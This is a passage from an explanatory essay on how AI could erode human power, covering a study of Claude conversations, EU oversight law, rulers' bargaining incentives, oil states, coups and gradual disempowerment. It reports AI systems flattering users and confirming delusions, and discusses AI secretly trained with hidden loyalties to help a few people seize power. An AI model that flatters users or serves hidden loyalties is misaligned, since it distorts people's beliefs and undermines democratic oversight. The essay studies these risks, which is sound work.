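Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This is narrower than Bales's idea of lost power. By their definition, even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation, so the assessor would not count as disempowered merely because she can't reject a settlement.

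A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated that potential as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user handed over many decisions across different parts of life. Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality was the most common kind, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

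With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in those about health and in those about society and culture. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because few people go back to a chatbot to report regret.

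In most of the worrying conversations, users asked for what Claude gave them, such as verdicts on their partners or scripts for difficult messages, and they rarely pushed back. Claude distorted reality mainly by agreeing with them, and seldom by inventing facts. Users also gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to others. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. People may like to defer, or they may be slow to notice how it harms them.

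All of these figures are rough. Another version of Claude classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe cases are also so rare that wrongly flagging one conversation in 2,000 would account for most of the 0.076%. The design can't show that Claude caused the harm, because nobody knows what these users would have done without it. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but so did signs that the users were vulnerable, and the researchers couldn't determine the cause.

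### Designing systems that people can overrule

Several of these findings suggest ways to help the assessor keep some real authority. She could write down her own estimate before seeing the software's. The insurer could remove the pre-ticked option and make it as easy to change a settlement as to approve one. The agent could show what it left out of the file. When she asks it to write a letter, it could point out anywhere the draft departs from her instructions.

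AI can also assess a person's work instead of replacing it. Fan reviews a trial with 968 participants in which people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The insurer's software could similarly comment on estimates the assessor makes herself. Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings face a different problem, because the thumbs-up results suggest that this training could reward the conversations that leave people with less say.

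An employer can also measure how much real authority its staff have. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for "reliance drills", which test whether people depend too much on AI. For example, the insurer could secretly add 20 settlements it knows are wrong to the assessor's queue. If she catches 16, her *E* is about 0.8, and if she catches four, it is about 0.2. The test depends on the company wanting to know the result, and the company would have to correct the wrong settlements before paying out any money.

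Keeping up a skill can mean accepting worse results or spending time on practice. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they use AI and 40.4% when they don't. If they did every tenth procedure without AI to stay in practice, they would miss adenomas in one to two more patients per hundred. Practising on recorded procedures would avoid that harm but take up their time. Neither is justified when losing the skill would be as harmless as forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

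### The legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

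None of this applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, including many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The Act protects formal authority better than real authority. A right to override the software doesn't help someone who can't tell when it is wrong, and making people aware of automation bias may do little, given that doctors trained in AI still followed bad advice. The competence requirement comes closer to protecting real authority, but the Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether overseers can still do the work unaided. The Act also leaves gaps in which systems need oversight. Its high-risk list includes software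 that evaluates workers' performance, so the insurer would have to provide human oversight of a system that scores the assessor. It wouldn't have to do so for the system that settles her claims, such as one for a burned kitchen, because in insurance the list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

EU data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the court in effect looked at who had real authority, and ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right belongs to the family with the burned kitchen, but it could also help the assessor, because regulators' guidance says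 that a human reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the result. An insurer that wanted her approval to count would therefore have a legal reason to make sure she could still estimate the cost of a kitchen herself.

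## Why governments and firms may stop needing people's consent

A legal requirement to involve the assessor matters because the insurer may soon have no other reason to need her. For fifteen years it could not settle claims without people like her. If it had halved their pay or told them to reject every claim for a kitchen fire, they could have refused to work and left claims unsettled. Once software settles the claims, hardly anyone will notice if they refuse. Several writers fear that governments could likewise stop needing their citizens' cooperation.

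### The bargaining argument

Rulers have selfish reasons to treat people well. They need people to work, pay taxes, and staff the army, the police and government offices. Because people can refuse, rulers offer them schools, courts, pensions and a say in government. If automation supplies the work, money and force instead, the threat of refusal loses its effect, and rulers have less reason to make new concessions or honour old ones.

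| What people supply | How they can withhold it | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Strikes, resignations, emigration | AI agents and robots |
| Taxes on wages | Evasion, protest, emigration | Taxes on AI companies, or income from state-owned AI |
| Soldiers, police and officials | Refusing orders, deserting | Drones, automated surveillance, AI administration |
| Votes | Voting for someone else | Nothing, as long as elections are free |

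The loss of leverage from work is the one in the earlier example, where withdrawing 1% of all labour cost 0.6% of output before automation and 0.09% after it. Taxes behave similarly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ output = *L* ÷ (1 + *εL*)

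Here *L* is the labour share and *ε* describes how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If *ε* is 0.5, a government can raise up to 46% of output by taxing work when the labour share is 60%, but only 8.6% when the share is 9%. In the earlier example output also grew tenfold, so the maximum revenue from work would nearly double. But most of what the government could tax would belong to the owners of machines.

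Military service has sometimes directly earned people a say in government. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting young men for the Vietnam War, and campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. If a government fought with drones instead of conscripts, campaigners would not have this argument.

Firms also need consent from their workers and customers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Google would have had less reason to give way if AI agents could have done the engineers' work. Customers can still put pressure on a firm by refusing to buy from it, but only if they have money to spend elsewhere.

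### Concessions under threat

In the best-known theory of why the rich shared power, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites feared a revolution, so they gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.

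In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites give the poor the vote instead of just handing out money because the poor wouldn't believe a promise to keep paying. The poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, and in the other years the rich have no reason to pay. The vote is more credible because it lets the poor set taxes in those years too.

Suppose that the rich can transfer at most 10 a year to the poor, that the poor value next year's money at 90% of this year's, and that a revolution would be worth 60 to them. With the vote, they get 10 every year, which is worth 100 today. Without it, they get 10 now and 10 in any later year when they can threaten a revolution. If that happens with probability *q* each year, then

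value of concessions without the vote = 10 + 90*q*

If the threat arises one year in ten, concessions are worth 19, so the poor would rather revolt and the rich have to extend the vote. If it arises seven years in ten, concessions are worth 73. The poor then accept the money, and the rich keep power. A well-organised working class may therefore win payments but no control. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. (German men could already vote for the national parliament, but it didn't choose the government.)

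Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction to the paper in 2018. The numbers here avoid one gap in the original argument, because the poor would turn down a single payment of 10 even if they expected to win the vote at the next threat.

If automated policing cut the value of an uprising from 60 to 10, and a threat arose one year in ten, the rich could prevent a revolution by paying about 5 in those years and nothing in the others. They would never need to extend the vote.

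But in this model the poor can bargain only by threatening force. They never strike, and the rich don't need their work. So the theory supports the worry about automated armies and police much better than the worry about automated office work. If AI took people's jobs but police and soldiers were still human, the model might even predict larger concessions to the poor, because a revolution is more attractive when wealth is more unequal.

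Historians also disagree about how much the threat of revolution drove democratic reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, but that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. Other historians think the vote was extended because elites came to believe in wider voting rights, because rival factions among them wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably played a part, especially in extending the vote to women. If elites' beliefs mattered, governments might go on respecting the vote after they no longer had to.

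### What the vote still does

Citizens of a democracy don't lose their vote when they lose their jobs. Pensioners are a useful test of the bargaining argument, because most of them no longer work and none can be conscripted. Yet public pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of most rich democracies, and politicians are afraid to cut them. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and that seems to be enough to protect their pensions. The comparison isn't perfect, since workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one, but it does show that a group can keep a great deal of political power after its work is no longer needed.

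The bargaining argument therefore also needs to explain how the vote could stop working. A government might ignore or cancel elections if it no longer depended on the people who would resist. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back once people have it. They admit that coups happen, but argue that it is hard to exclude people from politics once they have formed parties. Automation could make excluding them easier.

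Elections might continue but decide less. A finance minister who collects a third of the budget from three AI companies has a strong reason to give them what they want, particularly if those companies can move abroad. Voters could still replace the minister, but the next one would depend on the same companies.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from oil, without needing most of their citizens to work. They have little financial reason to educate children, because they don't need to tax what those children will earn. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect governments and companies that get their money from AI to have the same incentive. The series develops Laine's earlier essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which argued that AI that replaces labour would weaken society's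 incentive to care about people and entrench whoever already holds power.

Oil states vary widely, however. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person (slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014) and had each been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Irwin and colleagues, who also use the comparison with oil states, write that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which seems inconsistent with these figures.

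Eibl and Hertog think that oil-rich autocrats spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a long insurgency. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Oman also shows that a government can improve people's welfare without giving them control, since Omanis got clinics and schools while the sultan kept the power to decide.

The statistical evidence mostly concerns democracy. Ross (2013) reviewed it in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. He also found that oil increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with violent conflict in poorer countries.

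Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had challenged this in 2011. They objected that countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. Saudi Arabia, for example, might well have been a monarchy even if nobody had found oil there. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of differences that never change, and found no resource curse.

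Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced resource curse from about 1980 on. They argue that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments in developing countries captured them in the 1970s. Splitting a long period in two makes it easy to find a pattern, but the date they chose matches a real change in who got the money.

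Ross's evidence is therefore fairly good for the last few decades. But it mainly shows that oil helps dictators stay in power, not that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil but those that were already quite democratic did not.

Norway is the most encouraging case. It was already a democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its national oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. But by Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue. The government still relies heavily on taxing people, and its hospitals and schools would close without them. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well while it needs its citizens, but no country has yet shown how a democracy would behave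 if it didn't.

### How AI income differs from oil income

The resource curse could be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil adds income without replacing anyone outside the oil industry. A Norwegian nurse has as much power to strike as she would without oil, and probably more, since the state can afford to pay her. AI that could do her job would bring in income but also weaken her position. Even the harshest oil state needs human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI could reduce that need. Oil also runs out, which is partly why Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries, while AI keeps improving.

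Other differences point the opposite way. A government can claim the oil under its country, but income from AI currently goes first to private companies and their shareholders. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil started to protect dictators only once the state received the profits. A government that has to tax AI companies may come to depend on them, but it doesn't have an independent income.

AI companies also need customers, and most of their customers are currently people or businesses that sell to people. An oil state, by contrast, can sell to foreigners and ignore its own population's purchasing power. Drago and Laine reply that AI companies could increasingly trade with one another and with governments, for example in energy, computer chips and weapons. That is possible, but someone still has to want the economy's final products, and if hardly anyone has money, the economy will produce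 what the few people who have it want.

Finally, much of the AI industry is in the United States, which was a democracy long before that industry developed. The comparison with oil therefore gives more reason to worry about people already living under dictatorships than about Americans. Countries that only buy AI may be more like countries that import oil. Their governments would get no windfall and could lose wage tax revenue while the profits went abroad.

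### When a few people no longer need the rest

The argument so far doesn't require anyone to plot, but the change could happen faster if a small group wanted power. Seizing a country normally takes the cooperation of thousands of people, such as officers who pass on orders, soldiers who obey them and officials who keep public services running. Many attempts fail because too many of these people refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this obstacle if it did their work and was loyal to a few leaders.

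Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 50 officers, each 95% likely to obey. The chance that they all obey is about 8%. If machines that always obey replace 45 of them, the chance rises to 77%. Real soldiers watch what others do, so their decisions aren't independent, and one refusal seldom stops a coup. But the example shows why a democracy benefits from needing many people to carry out its orders, even if each is fairly obedient.

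Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could concentrate control. Heads of governments or companies could openly deploy AI systems that obey only them. Someone could secretly train systems to be loyal to one person. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, and that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent dominance.

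The obvious defences are to stop any one person from commanding all the systems, to let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and to make military AI refuse illegal orders. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that the US government should ask AI companies to have their systems obey the government over the company if the two conflict. This would guard against a coup by a company, but not against a president who refused to leave office, unless the systems put the law above the president's orders.

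Alexander also thinks power may stay too divided for anyone to seize it. If several companies and governments have AI systems of similar strength, no single group can easily overpower the rest. The risk of a takeover therefore depends a good deal on whether one developer gets far ahead of the others.

Davidson considers this danger more serious than all humans gradually losing power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that governments would have less reason to serve citizens whose work had no value. But he can't see why presidents and chief executives would lose power too if AI systems did what their owners wanted. He expects power to pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. In Bales's terms, most people would be dominated, but humanity would not be disenfranchised.

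### What each remedy restores

If people lose power because nobody needs their work, giving them money addresses only part of the problem. The main proposals differ in what they would give back to people.

| Remedy | What people get | Whether it gives them a say |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A regular payment | Indirectly, by letting them refuse bad terms |
| Tax on AI use | Public revenue | Only through the government that spends it |
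| Tax on capital, paid out as basic income | A share of the profits | Little, since the owners stay the same |
| Universal basic capital | A share of the ownership | Yes, if the shares carry votes |
| Political and workplace rights | A vote or a veto | Yes, if others still respect it |

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares most of these policies in a model where AI can eventually do every essential task. In the model, software stops being scarce because it is easy to copy, but chips and robots remain scarce, and their owners end up with nearly all income. The paper concludes that only policies aimed at this physical capital would reduce inequality in the long run.

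They favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. A high capital tax that paid for a basic income could spread after-tax income just as widely, but a few people would still own the machines and have the means and motive to lobby for smaller payments. People must not be able to sell their basic capital, or ownership would soon become concentrated again, just as voting power would if a company could buy votes for $1,000 each.

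The study measures inequality, so it doesn't show who would control the companies. If a public fund held the shares and its managers voted on everyone's behalf, citizens would own the companies roughly as a pension saver owns an oil company. They could get a good income and still have no influence over what the companies did.

Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, and companies already charge for them. With a 10% tax, a company that bills $1 for tokens would pay the government 10 cents. The firms that rent out computing power would check the token counts. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries with no AI companies of their own would also receive revenue.

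Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to lose its effect, because in their model it falls on payments for software, which shrink to almost nothing as a share of income. This may be too pessimistic about the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, since the price of tokens also covers the cost of the chips. A bigger problem with their proposal is that it exempts sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. The insurer would therefore pay no tax on the software that replaced the assessor, although a customer might pay it on a chatbot that plans her holiday.

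### Whether owning capital is enough

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that humans will not stay in charge of an automated economy just because they own it. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years.

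Millidge thinks the aristocrats lost out because the new wealth came from factories and railways instead of farmland, and mostly went to newcomers. Buying a share of everything would have been the best protection, but even today nobody can invest in every start-up, so existing owners miss some of the gains in each round of growth and their share shrinks. Suppose one group owns everything at first, and each time the economy doubles, half of the new wealth goes to newcomers and the rest to everyone who already owns something, in proportion to what they hold. The original group's share falls by a quarter with each doubling. After ten doublings the group is about 58 times richer but owns less than 6% of the economy.

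He adds that owners have little control over what they own. Managers know much more about a company than its shareholders do. If AI systems ran the companies and worked faster than anyone could follow, humans might lose control long before they lost their shares.

Whether the arithmetic applies to humanity depends on whether the newcomers are AI systems or other people, as they were in the nineteenth century. If AI systems can't own property, new fortunes will still belong to humans, though perhaps to very few of them. Davidson sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI systems keep their own money, since an owner can let software invest freely and still take the profits. He adds that governments could tax any earnings AI systems did have. One commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that if AI managers really served their owners, it would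 be as though a fixed share of the industrialists had worked to enrich the aristocrats. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest for AI systems that pursue their own aims, which he says companies have little direct reason to build.

Even if humans as a whole kept their capital, most people might not. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients estimated at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. The assessor owns at most a little of this capital, perhaps through her pension.

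### Using the vote while it works

Voters could change this. Alexander thinks that they might tax the very rich much more heavily once the economy no longer needed rich people to invest well, and that they would not tolerate immortal, unemployed plutocrats forever. Millidge also expects political power to outlast economic power, and thinks laws requiring human control of AI systems could do a lot of good.

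The aristocrats also controlled parliament, and they still lost power. On Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, they gave way because a much larger group could threaten revolution. Obedient software poses no such threat, so human voters might keep political control for longer than the aristocrats did. Voters would be less secure against a few humans who commanded the software.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in the politics of 33 parliaments, cites research in which citizens favoured regulating AI, slowing it down and protecting jobs, as well as compensation. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* recommends stronger unions, a say for workers over new technology, and antitrust enforcement. Some of these measures would last better than others. A union's power comes largely from the threat to strike, so it weakens as machines become able to do its members' jobs. A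 works council's legal veto can survive even when workers are easy to replace, but only if the government enforces the law.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how urgent this is. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to serve citizens. Davidson thinks preventing sudden takeovers is more pressing, because people can respond to a gradual loss of power as it happens, when they will understand it better and have AI to help them. He is probably right about which is more pressing, but people would be losing leverage while they were learning how to use it. That favours measures that would be hard to reverse. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote was worth more than money because the rich couldn't take it back once the danger had passed. Similarly, a government would probably find it harder to confiscate shares held in citizens' own names than to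 trim a basic income in the next budget.

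## How society as a whole could lose its say over the future

Votes, vetoes and shares give people a say only while parliaments, courts and companies respond to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that these institutions could stop responding to anyone, including the people nominally in charge. Their thesis, gradual disempowerment, is that replacing people with AI step by step could end human influence over society without any machine seizing power. This would be a slow route to what Bales calls disenfranchisement.

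### The six claims

Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, the state and culture broadly give people what they want, though not always justly, and nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They steer explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
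3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of steering weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

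Implicit steering includes more than bargaining. Suppose a claimant sends in her form three days late because she was in hospital, and the assessor pays her anyway. The assessor did what seemed reasonable to her, as clerks, nurses and police officers do every day, without anyone voting for it or threatening to strike. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this kind of steering because every society has always had it. For the same reason, nobody knows how much of it a society could lose before the results got worse. If people steer society mostly through votes and purchases, the third claim is much weaker.

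### Whether people ever had collective control

The first claim assumes that people have some control to lose. A commenter on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, an online essay about how such a loss could become final, doubts it. A majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre, because legal protections and procedures stand in the way, and even a supermajority couldn't do it quickly. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked at 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They concluded that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. (Later researchers pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these questions.)

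But the winners in that study were people too, so it concerns how people divide power among themselves, whereas the thesis is about whether people hold power at all. A large majority that cares enough can also elect a legislature that changes the law, even if it takes years. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as the collective capacity "to set and reset goals that determine what future it inhabits". By that definition, humanity can have control without anyone being in charge. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although no world authority could have ordered them to. The objection therefore shows that humanity's control is modest and very unequal, but humanity could still lose it.

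The same commenter argues that society began losing its say before AI, since companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold much of the power. This seems historically right, and it makes it harder to blame any particular decline on AI. The usual reply is the bargaining argument, that until now even corporations and bureaucracies have needed people to run them. But being needed has not always protected people. The Soviet government in the 1930s and the Chinese government around 1960 let millions of peasants starve while depending on their harvests.

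### How competition removes people

The third claim depends on competition pushing organisations to replace people even if their leaders would rather not. Suppose two groups of insurers start out the same size. One keeps people in charge of decisions and grows by 3% a year, while the other leaves decisions to software and grows by 8%. After 50 years the first group is more than four times its original size but has less than 9% of the market, so its managers have little influence over how insurance works even though they never handed decisions to software.

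Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. It is relative when people's share of influence shrinks, even if they grow richer, and absolute when they lose the means to meet even basic needs, which Bales would call incapacitation. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment when a resource such as land is in fixed supply. If people account for 9% of spending and automated businesses want the same land, people may end up with roughly 9% of it, however large their incomes are.

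I chose the growth rates for illustration, and the result depends on the gap between them. A government could close the gap at home by requiring every insurer to keep people in charge, but foreign competitors might still undercut those insurers.

Early on, most competition will probably be between people working alone and people working with AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this stage already carries a risk, because people working with AI could win by producing work faster or more cheaply, even if it reflects human values less well. Important work would then drift away from those values even though every team included a person.

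### The state and culture

A state that no longer needs its citizens' work may neglect them, as some oil states do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the people running the state could also lose control. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them, and explain existing law. They would then keep their formal authority but lose their real authority. Officials might come to see human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk.

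AI could shape culture by producing most of the articles, songs and films that people consume, and by becoming a companion to many of them. Ideas that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out, because a society needs people who can work. If machines did the work and also spread the ideas, this check on harmful ideas would disappear. Davidson, who is otherwise sceptical of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. But he expects people to keep most of the money and therefore to decide what sells. One of the paper's authors replied that culture largely determines what people want to buy.

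*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of the whole process because it is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust, but its source for this dates from 2014, before most of the relevant research. In one of the larger experiments since, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. This greatly changed what users saw but did not measurably change their political attitudes. Such an experiment can't show what happens when a whole society uses algorithmic feeds for years, so the effect of algorithms on politics remains disputed.

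### One rule through the whole loop

Suppose a country's law says that a person must approve every refusal of an insurance claim. One insurer technically complies but gives its reviewers only 20 seconds per refusal. The savings let it cut its premiums and win customers, and within a few years its rivals do the same.

The insurers now have high profits and few staff, and they campaign to replace the rule with automated audits. The regulator can't read millions of refusals, so it uses its own AI system to study them. The system reports that human review adds delay and catches almost no errors, which is true by this time because reviewers can't catch much in 20 seconds.

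Customers who wonder whether a refusal was fair ask a chatbot, which bases its answer on the regulator's report and on news stories that other AI systems wrote. Younger people grow up thinking of human judgement mainly as a source of bias. Parliament repeals the rule, and few voters object.

The insurers then close their review departments, and colleges stop training assessors. Banks and hospitals ask for the same exemption. Some years later, the software starts refusing claims that most people would want paid. A few politicians promise to bring back human review, but few people can still do it, and the first insurer to try would have to raise its premiums. All of this happens without any AI system disobeying instructions, and each step could be sensibly defended.

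Nobody has observed a full circuit like this one, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Link | What people have observed | What the thesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Firms hand decisions to software when it pays | Firms that keep people in charge lose most of the market |
| Politics | Companies turn money into influence, and did so long before AI | Even the people at the top lose control |
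| Culture | Algorithms choose much of what people see | Culture turns against people's own interests |
| The loop | Changes in one system affect the others | Losses feed on one another faster than people can correct them |

### Why a loop need not run away

Davidson asks why the three systems, which start out serving people fairly well, wouldn't keep one another doing so. In the example, angry claimants might have voted for longer reviews, or a newspaper might have timed the reviewers. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, saying that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the loss worse and leave out feedback that would slow it.

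Even a loop that does make things worse may stop by itself. Suppose people lose one unit of influence over the economy, and the effects on politics and culture come back to cost them a fraction *f* of that loss. The next trip round costs them a fraction *f* of the second loss, and so on. As long as *f* is below 1,

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − *f*)

The total loss is twice the first loss if *f* is 0.5, and ten times the first loss if *f* is 0.9. It is unlimited only if *f* reaches 1. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that *f* is above zero, but their conclusion requires it to be large, and nobody has measured it. This is probably the weakest part of their argument.

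### Whether faithful AI would prevent it

In the example, the chatbots and the regulator's system never warned anyone where things were heading. Critics think AI that faithfully served its users would have done so. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, an earlier version of the paper, expects leaders to ask their AI systems whether an arrangement would make them lose power, and to choose a different one if so. Self-interest would be enough to make leaders do this, without any coordination. Another commenter wanted a story in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems rather than shareholders or dictators.

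Davidson agrees with the critics, and guesses that a world where all humans lose power even though AI is faithful is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI.

The main reply is that governments and companies will deploy most AI systems, which will serve those institutions rather than individuals. In one author's scenario, a government AI's instructions are a compromise between factions that each keep trying to edit them. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one part of the power structure, and everyone else permanently loses influence. If the AI instead obeyed the president personally, it would turn a republic into a dictatorship.

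Another example from the paper is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century, and at first the king had a lot of say over the rates and could spend the money. It still collects in the king's name, but he no longer controls the rates or the spending. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne. The example shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that went with it, but it is weak evidence that rulers would lose power without noticing.

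An AI that faithfully serves one person can also reduce other people's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies AI assistants that help a user in an environment shared with a bystander. The bystander ends up with less effect on what happens next, although nobody intended it. If every landlord had a perfectly loyal AI negotiator, tenants might find that nothing they said made a difference. Tenants could get their own negotiators, but those might not be as good.

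People may not want to hear the warning. Steve Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI that gives people what they want won't make them wiser than they are. If a minister wants to keep his job until the next election, an AI that helps him do that is doing what he wants, even if the policy turns out badly in 20 years.

Davidson tried to write the story that the critics wanted. In it, about 20 companies lead in AI, and people come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. When the few who use truthful systems warn them, they take it as a personal attack. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely, and it is most plausible if the AI is somewhat unfaithful. I think this objection seriously weakens the claim that *everyone* would lose power, but it does much less to weaken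 the claim that ordinary people would, since a world in which a few hundred people keep control is hardly better for the assessor.

### Whether people would notice and coordinate

Jedlička thinks society is unlikely to lose its say gradually and without resistance, because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked revolts. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so a loss of control might not be global.

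These are better reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth or uniform than to expect people to win. The British government sent troops against the textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters did better, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought the rioters had held back threshing machines for years. Jedlička himself expects that people whose income depends on AI would form a powerful bloc in its defence. The insurance example also had no obvious moment to revolt. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

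Even if people do notice, they still have to agree to stop, and each country or company may gain by letting the others stop first. The table shows what one country gets each year, in made-up units.

| | Its rival keeps people in charge | Its rival removes them |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps people in charge | 3 | 0 |
| It removes them | 5 | 1 |

If the two countries faced this choice only once, each would do better by removing people, whatever the other did, and both would end up with 1 instead of 3. Davidson thinks cooperation is feasible because a few powerful countries and companies will face the choice repeatedly. If a country values each year's result at 90% of the previous year's, keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total. Breaking it is worth 14, because the country gets 5 in the first year but only 1 a year once the rival retaliates.

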